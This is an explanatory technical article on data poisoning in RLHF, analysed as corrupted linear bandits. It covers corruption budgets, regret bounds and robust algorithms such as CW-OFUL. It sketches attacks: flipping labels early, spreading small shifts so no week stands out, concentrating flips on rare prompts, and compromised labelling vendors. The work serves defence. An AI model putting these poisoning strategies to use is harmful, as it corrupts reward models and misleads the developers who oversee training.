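# What a limited number of falsified labels costs online learning from human preferences: corruption budgets, regret and reward models

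## Learning a reward from comparisons, and how regret measures the cost of errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as a tactful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. People see two outputs and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a network that assigns a numerical score to any output, and further training adjusts the system until its outputs score well. For language models, RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says it mostly teaches style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while other stages teach the question-and-answer format or train on problems whose answers a program can check.

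Every step after the comparisons are collected relies on honest labels. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) considers an adversary who flips preference labels, so that a language model may rank harmful content above harmless content. In the linear bandit, a simpler learning problem, the damage grows in proportion to the amount of falsified feedback, and in the worst case no algorithm can do better. Whether the same is true of reward models depends on how closely RLHF resembles a linear bandit.

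### The RLHF loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method and used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy, a neural network that picks the next action, acted in its environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward. The second chose pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far. With 700 human comparisons, policies trained this way performed nearly as well on the robotics tasks as policies trained on the true reward.

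The cycle is similar for a language model. The current policy generates two answers to a prompt, a person marks the better one, the reward model is trained on the new label, and the policy is updated using the revised scores. The updated policy then generates the next pair. Each such cycle is called a round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems trained in repeated rounds of this kind.

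The loop is online because past labels influence which answers people see next. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes online RLHF, where the policy that collects feedback in round t depends on the first t − 1 observations, from offline RLHF, where the learner receives a fixed log of comparisons that the fitted model cannot influence. Commercial practice lies somewhere between the two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely run the pipeline only once, but they do not update after every label either. Lambert describes vendors delivering human comparisons in weekly batches, and counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2.

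When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training, instead of adding new comparisons as training went on, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had seen only early behaviour, and its scores were unreliable for the behaviour that training later produced. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains more generally that the coverage of a fixed dataset limits what offline RLHF can achieve.

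In online learning, new comparisons can correct an early mistake caused by a falsified label. But the false label can also steer the policy away from the answers whose comparison would have exposed it. This cannot happen with a fixed log, because the pairs have already been collected.

### From score differences to probabilities

A person who compares two answers gives one bit of information, and a reward model needs a rule that connects this bit to a pair of scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of answers a and b, then

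P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward is preferred with probability 73%, and if they differ by 3, with probability 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

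An algorithm fits the model by searching for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, and it adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these values. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the recorded choice a low probability. If the model scores answer a two points above answer b, for example, it gives a an 88% chance of winning. A label in favour of b then causes an adjustment to the score difference about seven times as large (0.88 against 0.12) as a label in favour of a would.

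Even honest raters often give surprising labels. When the true score difference is 1, they choose the worse answer in 27% of comparisons. The fit can handle these labels because they occur at the rate the formula predicts, so at the true score difference the many weak pulls in one direction cancel the fewer strong pulls in the other. An adversary's flips don't follow that rate, and the adversary can use all of them on the comparisons where they change the outcome. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, but that assumption describes errors made at a constant rate and doesn't cover a rater who chooses when to be wrong.

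### Bandits, linear rewards and regret

In a bandit problem, a learner (the algorithm that chooses) repeatedly picks among options with unknown average rewards and learns only about the options it tries. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a gambler who faces many machines and must balance exploitation of those that have paid well against exploration of others that might pay better.

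In its simplest form, RLHF on language models treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. The reward applies to the whole answer, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. Lambert notes that the reinforcement learning literature sometimes calls this single-step structure a bandit problem. Because the prompt changes from round to round, and the available answers change with it, the problem is more precisely a contextual bandit.

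When the number of possible answers is unlimited, a learner cannot try them all, so it must infer the reward of untried answers from those it has tried. The linear contextual bandit is the simplest model for this. A feature vector of d numbers describes each option. The option's expected reward is the inner product of this vector with a vector of d weights, which are the same for every option and unknown to the learner. Suppose d = 2, the features are accuracy and length, and the weights are 1 and −0.5. An answer with features (0.8, 0.3) has expected reward 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and one with features (0.5, 0.1) has expected reward 0.45. The difference is 0.2, so by the Bradley–Terry formula people prefer the first answer only 55% of the time. The learner must recover the two weights from many such noisy comparisons.

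A real reward model partly resembles this. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a small linear layer on top of the network's final hidden state produces the score, so the score is also an inner product. In the bandit model, however, the features are known in advance, while training a reward model usually changes its features as well.

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing the best option from the start. The loss in each round is the true expected reward of the best available option minus that of the option chosen, and regret is the sum of these losses over all T rounds. When the learner shows two answers for comparison, Di and colleagues add the losses of both. If the best answer has an expected reward of 0.65 and the learner shows answers with 0.45 and 0.55, the round adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the regret. Because regret is calculated from true rewards and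 not from labels, a flipped label adds nothing to the regret of its own round. It can increase regret only by leading the learner to make worse choices in later rounds.

A learner that never improves and loses 0.1 in every round has a regret of 0.1 × T after T rounds. Good algorithms for linear bandits have regret of order d√T, which still grows with T, but their average loss per round is of order d/√T, which goes to zero. With d = 20, this average is 0.2 after 10,000 rounds, 0.02 after a million and 0.002 after a hundred million.

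Developers of a language model may not mind a few bad answers during training if the final model is good, but regret during training also bears on the final model's quality. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, under suitable conditions, a bound on regret converts into a bound on the number of samples needed to reach a policy of given quality. This is because, if prompts come from the same source throughout, a policy drawn at random from all those used in the run has an expected loss equal to the average regret.

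Regret of O(d√T) is at most a fixed constant times d√T. A lower bound of Ω(d√T) means that every algorithm has regret of at least a fixed constant times d√T on some problem in the class. A tilde, as in Õ(d√T), means that the bound also leaves out logarithmic factors such as log T.

The factors these symbols omit can be large. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) gives the standard upper bound for linear bandits. With d = 20, T = 1,000,000, all scale parameters equal to 1 and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the full formula gives about 940,000, while d√T is only 20,000. For noise of the same scale, *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) has a lower bound of d√T/16, which is 1,250. Proofs therefore establish how regret grows with d and T far more precisely than how large it is, and the 20,000 figure does not predict the regret of any particular run.

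### A million comparisons, a thousand of them false

To compare the later results, suppose a learner goes through T = 1,000,000 comparisons, the reward depends on d = 20 features, and an adversary flips C = 1,000 labels. C is the corruption budget, the most that the adversary may change over the whole run, which for preference labels is the number of flips. A million comparisons is realistic, since Lambert gives about that many preference pairs for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model. Twenty features is far too few for a real reward model, whose hidden state usually has thousands of entries. But with d = 4,000, d√T would be 4 million, twice the largest possible regret over a million rounds if all rewards lie between −1 and 1.

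The benchmark result for corrupted feedback comes from He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. For a learner that receives numerical rewards and knows the budget C, they prove an upper bound of Õ(d√T + dC), and earlier work supplies a lower bound of the same order. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the example gives

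- d√T = 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 for learning from honest feedback,
- dC = 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 for the falsified feedback.

An adversary who controls one label in a thousand doubles the regret, from 20,000 to 40,000, and raises the average loss per round from 0.02 to 0.04. The two terms are equal because C equals √T in this example. Each false label adds 20 units to the regret, which is more than the learner could lose in any single round. The false labels would also be hard to spot. If the typical pair of answers differed by 1 in reward, about 269,000 of the million honest labels would favour the worse answer anyway.

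Still, a corruption term that is only added to the clean regret is a good result by the field's standards. He and colleagues list an earlier algorithm for the same problem with a corruption term of order dC√T. In the example that is 20 million, ten times the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. Under the additive bound, the adversary contributes dC/T to the average loss, which shrinks to zero over a longer run if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons.

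So far, the learner has observed numerical rewards, known the features, and faced noise that averages out in the observations that aren't falsified. In RLHF, the learner observes only which of two answers a person preferred, and it has to learn the features along with the reward. If falsifying C observations adds about dC to the regret in the linear bandit, does falsifying C preference labels add about as much when the learner is training a reward model?

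## What a corruption budget counts

In the bound Õ(d√T + dC), C is a sum of changes to numerical rewards. Some papers on corrupted feedback measure falsification differently, so the same attack can have a budget of 1,000 in one paper and 31,600 in another.

### Changes, flips, shifts and fractions

He and colleagues define C for an adversary that acts last in each round. The learner chooses an option, the environment generates an honest reward, and the adversary adds a number c_t to it before the learner sees it. The budget limits the total size of these changes:

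C = |c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_T| = Σ|c_t|.

Raising one reward from 0.4 to 0.9 uses 0.5 of the budget. Options the learner did not choose produce no reward, so they use none of the budget.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, summed the largest change in each round instead. Their adversary sets a change c_t(a) for every option a before the learner chooses, and the total is C′ = Σ max_a |c_t(a)|. If the changes to three options are 0.1, 0 and 0.8 and the learner picks the first, the round adds 0.1 to C and 0.8 to C′. The change to the chosen option cannot exceed the largest change, so C ≤ C′.

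Both sums grow in proportion to the size of each change. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) also uses a root measure, C_r = √(T Σc_t²), which gives large changes extra weight. C is T times the mean size of the changes, and C_r is T times their root mean square, which is never smaller than the mean. So C ≤ C_r, with equality only when the change is the same size in every round. If no change exceeds 1, C_r is at most √(CT). Wei and colleagues define c_t as the largest change over all options. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) lists a second version that counts only the change to the chosen option. The comparisons below use the second version.

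A preference label is 0 or 1, so a flip always changes it by 1, and the sum of changes equals the number of flipped labels. Di and colleagues point out that two conventions in the bandit literature, adding up the sizes of the changes and counting the corrupted rounds, therefore give the same total.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, set a limit ω on the total shift in preference probabilities. If an ideal rater would prefer the first answer in round t with probability p*_t and the actual source prefers it with probability p_t, then Σ|p_t − p*_t| may not exceed ω. The chance of a flipped label in any round is at least as large as the shift in probability, so the total shift never exceeds the expected number of flips, and it can be much smaller. For example, when two answers are equally good, an adversary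 who flips the label without looking at it adds 1 to C but nothing to the total shift, because the probability stays at 50%.

The falsification can also happen one step earlier, in the rater's perception of quality. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds an error c_t to the difference in reward between two answers before a formula such as Bradley–Terry converts it into a probability. At a true difference of 1, an error of −0.1 lowers the better answer's chance of being preferred from 73.1% to 71.1%, while flipping the label reverses the outcome. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so perception errors that add up to 1,000 shift the probabilities by at most 250 in total.

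For a fixed dataset, a natural measure of corruption is the fraction ε of comparisons that are false. Shi and colleagues cite a guarantee for offline RLHF that uses this measure. If ε is constant in an online run, then C = εT, and the corruption part of the average loss is dC/T = dε, however long the run lasts. With d = 20 and ε = 0.001, this part is 0.02, ten times the average loss from honest feedback after 100 million comparisons. Shi and colleagues similarly prove that if ω grows in proportion to T, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that goes to zero.

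### Three attacks with the same total

Suppose the million comparisons arrive in 50 weekly batches of 20,000, and the two answers in each pair differ by 1 in reward. Honest raters then prefer the better answer 73.1% of the time.

In the first attack, the adversary reverses 1,000 votes for the better answer, all in the first week. The better answer's share of that week's votes falls to 68.1%, and a model fitted to those votes estimates the difference at 0.76. By the end of the run, the better answer's share of all votes is 73.0%, and the estimate has recovered to 0.995.

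In the second attack, the adversary lowers the better answer's chance of winning by 0.001 in each of the million comparisons. The final estimate is again about 0.995, but no week stands out.

The third attack puts all 1,000 flips on one rare kind of prompt, which occurs in 2,000 comparisons. The flips reduce the number of votes for the better answer from about 1,462 to 462. If the model learns about these prompts only from their own comparisons, it estimates the score difference at −1.2 and so scores the worse answer higher. Its scores for all other prompts are unaffected.

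| Measure | 1,000 flips in one week | Shift of 0.001 everywhere | 1,000 flips on a rare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes seen, C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sum of largest changes, C′ | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more |
| Root measure, C_r | 31,600 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Flipped labels | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total shift in probability, ω | up to 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
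| Fraction false, ε | 0.1% | about 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the root measure distinguishes the even shift from the two sets of flips. Wei and colleagues introduced it partly to recover results on model error, which often use T times the largest error in any round. That product is 1,000 for the even shift and a million for either set of flips. C = 1,000 can result from an adversary reversing a few labels or from a model that is slightly wrong everywhere.

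The number of flips in the second attack is random. The adversary produces the shift by reversing each vote for the better answer with a probability of about 0.0014. This gives an average of 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 32, so around half of all runs would exceed a strict limit of 1,000. Lykouris and colleagues require the limit to hold in every possible run, whereas *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) treats the corruption level as a random variable and states its bounds in terms of its actual value in each run.

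Every measure in the table gives the first and third attacks the same value, because each adds up all rounds regardless of timing or prompt. But timing can decide the outcome. Lykouris and colleagues describe a standard algorithm that tries all options in turn and permanently drops those that look clearly worse. An adversary who falsifies on the order of log T early rounds can make it drop the best option. After the exploration phase, the same falsifications would come too late to do this. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) mentions earlier work that limits the corrupted share of every initial stretch of the run. A limit of 0.1% would allow only 20 false labels in the first week, but still 1,000 in the last week, or 1,000 spread evenly over the year on a rare prompt.

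The third attack also adds little regret. Even if the learner shows two copies of the worse answer every time the rare prompt comes up, it loses at most 2 × 2,000 = 4,000, compared with the 20,000 that the benchmark allows for learning from honest feedback. A run can therefore have low regret and still produce a reward model that is wrong about every prompt of one kind. A developer who worries about those prompts would have to measure the fraction of false labels among them separately, which here is 50%.

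### What the adversary knows when it acts

A strong adversary sees the learner's choice and the honest feedback before deciding whether to falsify anything. Di and colleagues and He and colleagues assume such an adversary. So does *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020), whose adversary also knows the true reward weights. A weak adversary must commit to any falsification before the learner chooses. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, it still sees the honest rewards of all options and the probability that the learner will pick each one, but not which option the random draw will select.

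*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) explains that an adversary can need a far smaller budget if it knows which option the learner has chosen before it changes the reward. Suppose the best option has an average reward of 0.9 and the second best 0.5. An adversary wants the best option to look worse, and the learner, once misled, tries it only 500 times in a million rounds. A strong adversary, which sees each choice, lowers the reward by slightly more than 0.4 those 500 times, for a total change of just over 200. A weak adversary cannot tell when the learner will try the best option, so it must lower that option's reward in every round, for a total of over 400,000. For K unrelated options and a known budget, Wang and colleagues find that a strong adversary can cause K times as much regret as a weak one with the same budget.

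Liu and colleagues show that the choice between C and C′ is equivalent to the choice of when the adversary attacks. A strong adversary's reactions can be listed in advance, with one change for each option the learner might pick. C is the total when the budget counts only the change for the option the learner picks, and C′ is the total when it counts the largest change on the list. Under C′, the adversary gains nothing by waiting to see the learner's choice. A guarantee in terms of C thus covers strong adversaries, and one in terms of C′ covers weak ones.

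For linear bandits with a fixed set of options, regret is at most Õ(d√T + min{dC, √d·C′}), and known lower bounds match both corruption terms up to logarithmic factors. With d = 20 and a budget of 1,000, the corruption term is 20,000 against a strong adversary and about 4,500 against a weak one.

The difference arises because the algorithm chooses options at random. In each phase, it draws options from a carefully chosen distribution, estimates their rewards, and discards those whose estimates fall short by more than a margin that allows for the budget. Suppose there are 20 options, each with its own feature, and the algorithm draws them equally often. It sees a given option's reward in only one round out of 20 on average, so it multiplies each observation by 20 to estimate the average reward. A strong adversary waits until the option comes up, so every unit of falsification counts 20 times.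 A weak adversary uses up budget in every round, including the 19 out of 20 in which another option comes up, so each unit counts only once on average. When options share features, the separation is smaller. The multiplier can still reach d in a single round, but its root mean square over the random draws is at most √d, which is the source of the √d in the bound.

A deterministic learner, which makes no random choices, loses this advantage because the adversary can predict the next option and falsify only that one. This makes C′ equal to C, and Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has a worst-case penalty of order dC′. The algorithm of He and colleagues is deterministic because it always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. For contextual bandits, where the available options change from round to round, as they do with prompts, Liu and colleagues leave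 open whether the penalty against a weak adversary is √d·C′ or dC′.

Randomness is unlikely to help much in RLHF. A language model draws its answers at random, but the rater reads both before labelling them, so the adversary acts after the draw. Di and colleagues choose the strong adversary for this reason.

### Annotators, users and labelling vendors

The flip count closely fits a paid annotator who lies, because the annotator reads both answers, knows which one is better and decides whether to report it, just as the strong adversary does. Someone who supplies 1,000 of the million labels can flip at most 1,000. The count fits less well for an annotator who clicks at random without reading the answers. At a reward difference of 1, about 500 of this person's 1,000 labels would differ from those of an independent honest rater, but the preference probability for each label moves only from 73.1%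 to 50%, a total shift of 231. Here ω is the better measure, because the annotator has no honest judgement to flip.

A user who games a thumbs-up button rates one answer at a time, so the original C for numerical rewards applies. The user is a strong adversary because they see the answer before rating it. The closest example in the bandit literature is the click fraud described by Lykouris and colleagues, in which bots run searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and then don't click on it, so that it appears unpopular. The number of false ratings has no fixed limit, since anyone can open more accounts. If such users make up a steady share ε of the traffic, then C = εT, and the loss they cause doesn't shrink over time.

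The bots also choose which prompts to submit, and the budget doesn't count that choice. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, allow any set of options in each round, so a flood of strange prompts with honest ratings leaves C at zero. But regret is measured on the prompts that arrive, so if many of them come from bots, low regret is weaker evidence that the model serves everyone else well.

A compromised labelling vendor is harder to fit into any of these definitions. A vendor that returns 20,000 labels at a time can look through the whole batch and flip the 1,000 labels that would do the most damage, whereas the adversary of Di and colleagues must decide whether to flip each label before the next pair appears. The budget is also likely to be large. Over a million rounds, a vendor that supplies 10% of the labels could flip 100,000, and with d = 20 the term dC is then 2 million. Each round shows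 two answers, so the bound guarantees very little, because it allows an average loss of 1 per answer, half the largest loss possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Several vendors labelling the same comparisons would match the setting of Shi and colleagues, but they use a single limit ω for all sources, so it has to be large enough for the worst one.

A vendor may also be able to alter the prompts and answers. In the protocols of He and colleagues and Di and colleagues, the adversary changes only the reward or the label, and the learner's record of the options is correct. If a vendor swaps the two answers in the record, the swap has the same effect as a flipped label and can be counted as one. If the vendor replaces an answer with a different text after the rater has judged it, the learner attaches the rater's honest label to the wrong features, and the change is not included in a count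 of flipped labels.

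## Why the penalty in linear bandits is proportional to the budget

An adversary can make a good option look ordinary by lowering its reward each time the learner tries it, until the budget runs out. Counting how many times this can happen gives a lower bound of order dC on any algorithm's regret, where d is the dimension of the feature space and C is the budget. An algorithm that matches this bound came later. It gives less weight to feedback about directions in feature space that the learner has hardly explored.

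### Hiding one good option among d

Suppose one of d options has an expected reward of 0.7 and the others have 0.5, and the learner doesn't know which is better. Whenever it tries the better option, a strong adversary subtracts 0.2 from the reward. Each such trial uses 0.2 of the budget, so C = 1,000 lasts for 5,000 of them. Until then, the data look the same whichever option is better, so the learner cannot rule out any option it has tried fewer than 5,000 times. Trying an ordinary option 5,000 times adds 5,000 × 0.2 = 1,000 to the regret, which equals C.

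The size of the gap between the better option and the others cancels out of the total loss. If the better option is ahead by Δ, the adversary can hide this for C/Δ trials, and each trial of an ordinary option loses Δ, so the learner loses C by testing each ordinary option. A smaller gap uses less of the budget per trial and stays hidden for longer, but the learner also loses less per round. If the learner tests the d options in turn, it goes through about half of them before it reaches the better one, so it loses about dC/2 on average. The gap only affects how long the testing takes. With d = 20 and C = 1,000, testing every option takes 100,000 rounds if Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds if Δ = 0.02.

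The argument requires options that give no information about one another. In a linear bandit, options meet this requirement when each has its own feature, and d features allow only d such options. The penalty therefore grows with the number of features, not the number of options, which may be unlimited.

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that for every d there is a problem with d options on which any algorithm, even one that knows the budget C, has regret of order dC with probability at least 1/2. They consider d possible problems without noise. In problem i, option i has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. Whenever the learner chooses option i, the adversary lowers the 1 to 0, until its budget runs out. Suppose d = 20 and C = 1,000. In the first 10,000 rounds, the learner can try at most ten options 1,000 times each. If the good option is among the others, the learner has chosen it in fewer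 than 1,000 of these rounds and lost 1 in each of the rest. Its regret is over 9,000, nearly half of dC. A learner that knows the budget knows how long to test each option, but it still has to run the tests.

A weak adversary cannot do as much damage this way, because it has to lower the good option's reward in every round. Its budget C′ runs out after C′/Δ rounds, and the learner has lost at most C′ by then. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of order √d·C′ for weak adversaries, which comes from a different construction in work on model error.

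Ordinary noise causes regret even when no labels are falsified. He et al. quote a standard lower bound for the case where the options are all vectors of length at most 1 and the noise has scale 1. For every algorithm, there is a vector of reward weights with length d/√(48T) for which the expected regret is at least d√T/(16√3). With d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, this length is 0.0029, so even the best option has an expected reward of only 0.0029 per round, or about 2,900 over the whole run. The lower bound on regret is 722, a quarter of that. The algorithm can't avoid this regret because the weights are too small to measure. Spread evenly over 20 features, each would be about 0.00065, while a million observations divided among 20 directions leave a standard error of about 0.0045 in each weight. The bound uses weights of this size because larger ones would be easier to estimate and smaller ones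 would leave less reward to lose.

Together, the two results show that every algorithm has regret of at least order max(d√T, dC) on some problem. This is the same order as d√T + dC, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. Di and Gu (2026) add in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that such lower bounds hold only up to order T, since no learner can lose more than a fixed amount per round. In the example, dC reaches T when C = 50,000, or 5% of all feedback.

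### From multiplying the regret to adding to it

When the options are unrelated and the budget is known, a similar upper bound is easy to obtain. If the learner has tried an option n times, the adversary can shift the average of those rewards by at most C/n. The learner therefore adds C/n to its margin of error and discards an option only if it trails by more than the margins. After a few times C/Δ trials, the extra margin is smaller than the gap Δ. The hiding argument gave the same number of trials, so falsification adds about C to the regret for each option. Bogunovic and colleagues describe an elimination algorithm of this type, due to Lykouris and colleagues, as near-optimal when the budget is known.

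The main regret bound of Lykouris and colleagues, for a learner that doesn't know C, is KC times the clean regret, where K is the number of options. The clean regret is of order Σ1/Δ_a, where Δ_a is the gap by which option a falls short of the best. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* replaced the product with a sum, KC + Σ1/Δ_a. Its algorithm occasionally retries apparently bad options instead of discarding them for good, and each stage relies only on data from the stage before, so an early falsification cannot mislead it for the rest of the run. With K = 20, C = 1,000 and gaps of 0.1, the sum is about 20,200 and the product is 3.8 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The product is not a useful bound here, because regret over a million rounds cannot exceed 100,000.

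(Lykouris and colleagues calculate regret from the falsified rewards, while most later papers use the honest ones. Bogunovic and colleagues note that the two versions differ by at most a constant times C, so the choice does not affect these comparisons.)

The margin C/n does not help when the learner rarely sees the same option twice, as with answers to ever-changing prompts. For one fixed list of options, Bogunovic and colleagues have the learner repeat each selected option many times and average the results, which gives a corruption term of order d^(3/2)·C. Zhao and colleagues allow the options to change freely, but their corruption term is dC√T. Wei and colleagues removed the √T for changing options, but their bound has much higher powers of d and their method requires a search that is too slow to run in practice. Without corruption, their bound still includes d^4.5·√T, which falls below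 T only after d⁹ rounds, or 512 billion for d = 20.

*Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) assumes that the sets of options are random draws from one distribution. It turns each candidate weight vector into a single artificial option, whose features are the average, across contexts, of the features of the option that vector would select. The set of options is then fixed, so existing methods for fixed sets apply. The table gives the corruption term of each bound for d = 20, T = 1,000,000 and a budget of 1,000, again without constants and logarithms.

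| Result | Options offered | Corruption term | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | any set in each round | dC′√T | 20 million |
| Wei and colleagues | any set in each round | d⁴C′ | 160 million |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | one fixed list | d^(3/2)·C | 89,000 |
| Hanna and colleagues | random sets | d^(3/2)·C′ | 89,000 |
| He and colleagues | any set in each round | dC | 20,000 |

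Bogunovic and colleagues also analyse a greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest predicted reward and never explores on purpose. If the features vary randomly in every direction, its regret is of order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀, where λ₀ measures the variation in the direction that varies least. Because feature vectors of length at most 1 cannot have a λ₀ above 1/d, the corruption term is still at least dC. In simulations with 25 options per round, the regret of this learner and of two standard exploring algorithms rose roughly linearly with C.

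### How a false reward misleads ordinary regression

The algorithm of He and colleagues, CW-OFUL, modifies an older one called OFUL from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. OFUL estimates the reward weights by ridge regression. From the options x_i chosen so far and their rewards r_i, it finds the vector θ that minimises

λ|θ|² + Σ(θ·x_i − r_i)².

The first term keeps the estimate small while data are scarce. The algorithm also maintains a d × d design matrix V = λI + Σx_i x_iᵀ, which records how much it has explored each direction in feature space. From this matrix it computes its uncertainty about any option x:

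u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

If the learner has tried n options of length 1 along a single axis, its uncertainty along that axis is about 1/√n, like the standard error of an average.

The confidence radius β converts this uncertainty into a margin of error, β·u(x). The radius has to be large enough that every option's predicted reward lies within this margin of its true reward. In each round, OFUL picks the option with the highest sum of predicted reward and margin, so an option can win because its predicted reward is high or because the learner knows little about it.

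With honest feedback, a radius of order √d is enough, about 4.5 for d = 20. False rewards add an error to the regression. He and colleagues show that if the adversary changes reward i by c_i, this error is at most Σ|c_i|·u(x_i), measured in the same units as β. When λ = 1, u is 1 for a direction the learner has never explored, so the sum can be as large as C. To cover this worst case, the learner would have to widen its radius from 4.5 to about 1,004. The margin for an option tried n times in isolation would then be 1,004/√n, which stays above 1 until after a million trials, so the learner would explore for the entire run. The corruption part of the regret bound is C√(dT), or about 4.5 million in the example, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 2 million.

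Keeping the radius at 4.5 is not safe either. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack that makes unprotected linear algorithms choose the option the adversary wants in almost every round, while the total change to the rewards grows only as the logarithm of T.

The radius needs to be 1,004 only if the adversary can put its whole budget into one reward. If no change exceeds 1, the error in the regression is at most √(Σc_i²), because a least-squares fit to the changes never has a larger root sum of squares than the changes themselves. With C = 1,000 this is about 32, and the radius rises to 36. The corruption term becomes √(dCT), about 141,000, which is still seven times dC. This term equals √d·C_r, where C_r is the root measure that gives large changes extra weight. Liu and colleagues list a bound of this form for earlier methods.

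### Uncertainty weighting

CW-OFUL gives each observation a weight in the regression:

w = min{1, α/u(x)}.

The designer sets the threshold α in advance. If the uncertainty about the chosen option is below α, the observation counts in full. Above α, its weight is inversely proportional to the uncertainty. The regression now minimises λ|θ|² + Σw_i(θ·x_i − r_i)², and the design matrix sums the terms w_i x_i x_iᵀ.

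Suppose there are two features, with design matrix diag(100, 2) and α = 0.2. The learner has explored the first axis thoroughly and the second hardly at all. For an option of length 1 along the first axis, u = √(1/100) = 0.1, so the weight is 1. For one along the second axis, u = √(1/2) = 0.71, so the weight is 0.2/0.71 = 0.28. If the adversary changes a reward by 1 on the second axis, ordinary regression shifts the estimated coefficient by 1/3, while weighted regression shifts it by 0.28/2.28 = 0.12. On the first axis, a change of 1 shifts the estimate by only 0.01 even at full weight.

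By construction, w·u(x) is at most α. The uncertainty about a given option can only fall as the learner collects more data, so this limit still holds in later rounds. The total error from false rewards is therefore at most Σ|c_i|·α = αC, whichever rounds the adversary picks and however large the individual changes are. With α = √d/C, this bound is √d, or 4.5 in the example, so the radius only has to double from 4.5 to 9.

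CW-OFUL computes the weight from the option's features before it sees the reward, so an honest reward and a false one for the same option get the same weight. The weighting therefore doesn't detect false rewards, and the estimate may be as wrong as before. In the running example, with α = 0.0045 and λ = 1, suppose the adversary lowers each of the first 1,000 rewards along some new direction by 1. The error in that direction is about 1.0 with ordinary regression and 0.9 with the weighted version. Ordinary regression counts all 1,000 observations in full, so its uncertainty is only 0.03. With a radius of 4.5, its margin is 0.14, which is too small to cover the error, so the learner may abandon a good option. The weighted version counts the same 1,000 observations as if they were about ten, so its uncertainty is 0.31 and its margin is 2.8, which covers the error. The learner therefore keeps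 trying options in this direction after the adversary has spent its budget.

Weighting also reduces the influence of honest feedback, which slows learning. In the example with two features, ordinary regression needs 23 more observations along the second axis to reduce its uncertainty from 0.71 to 0.2, while weighted regression needs about 37. A smaller α protects better against false rewards but slows learning further.

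### Adding up the losses

To bound regret using the margin of error, He and colleagues first bound the loss in a single round. The best option's true reward is at most its predicted reward plus its margin. The learner chose the option with the highest such sum, so the chosen option's sum is at least as large. The chosen option's predicted reward exceeds its true reward by at most its margin, so the loss is at most twice that margin, 2β·u(x_t).

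It remains to add up the uncertainties u(x_t) over all rounds. Each observation reduces the uncertainty in its direction, which limits the total. Along a single axis with full weights, the squared uncertainties are roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they add up to about log T. In d dimensions, the sum of w·u² is at most of order d log T. The proof uses this fact differently for two groups of rounds (logarithms omitted):

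- In rounds with w = 1, the squares add up to about d. The sum of the uncertainties themselves is largest when it is spread evenly over all T rounds, which gives √(dT).
- In rounds with w < 1, the weight is exactly α/u, so u = w·u²/α. The sum is at most d/α, and T does not appear in it.

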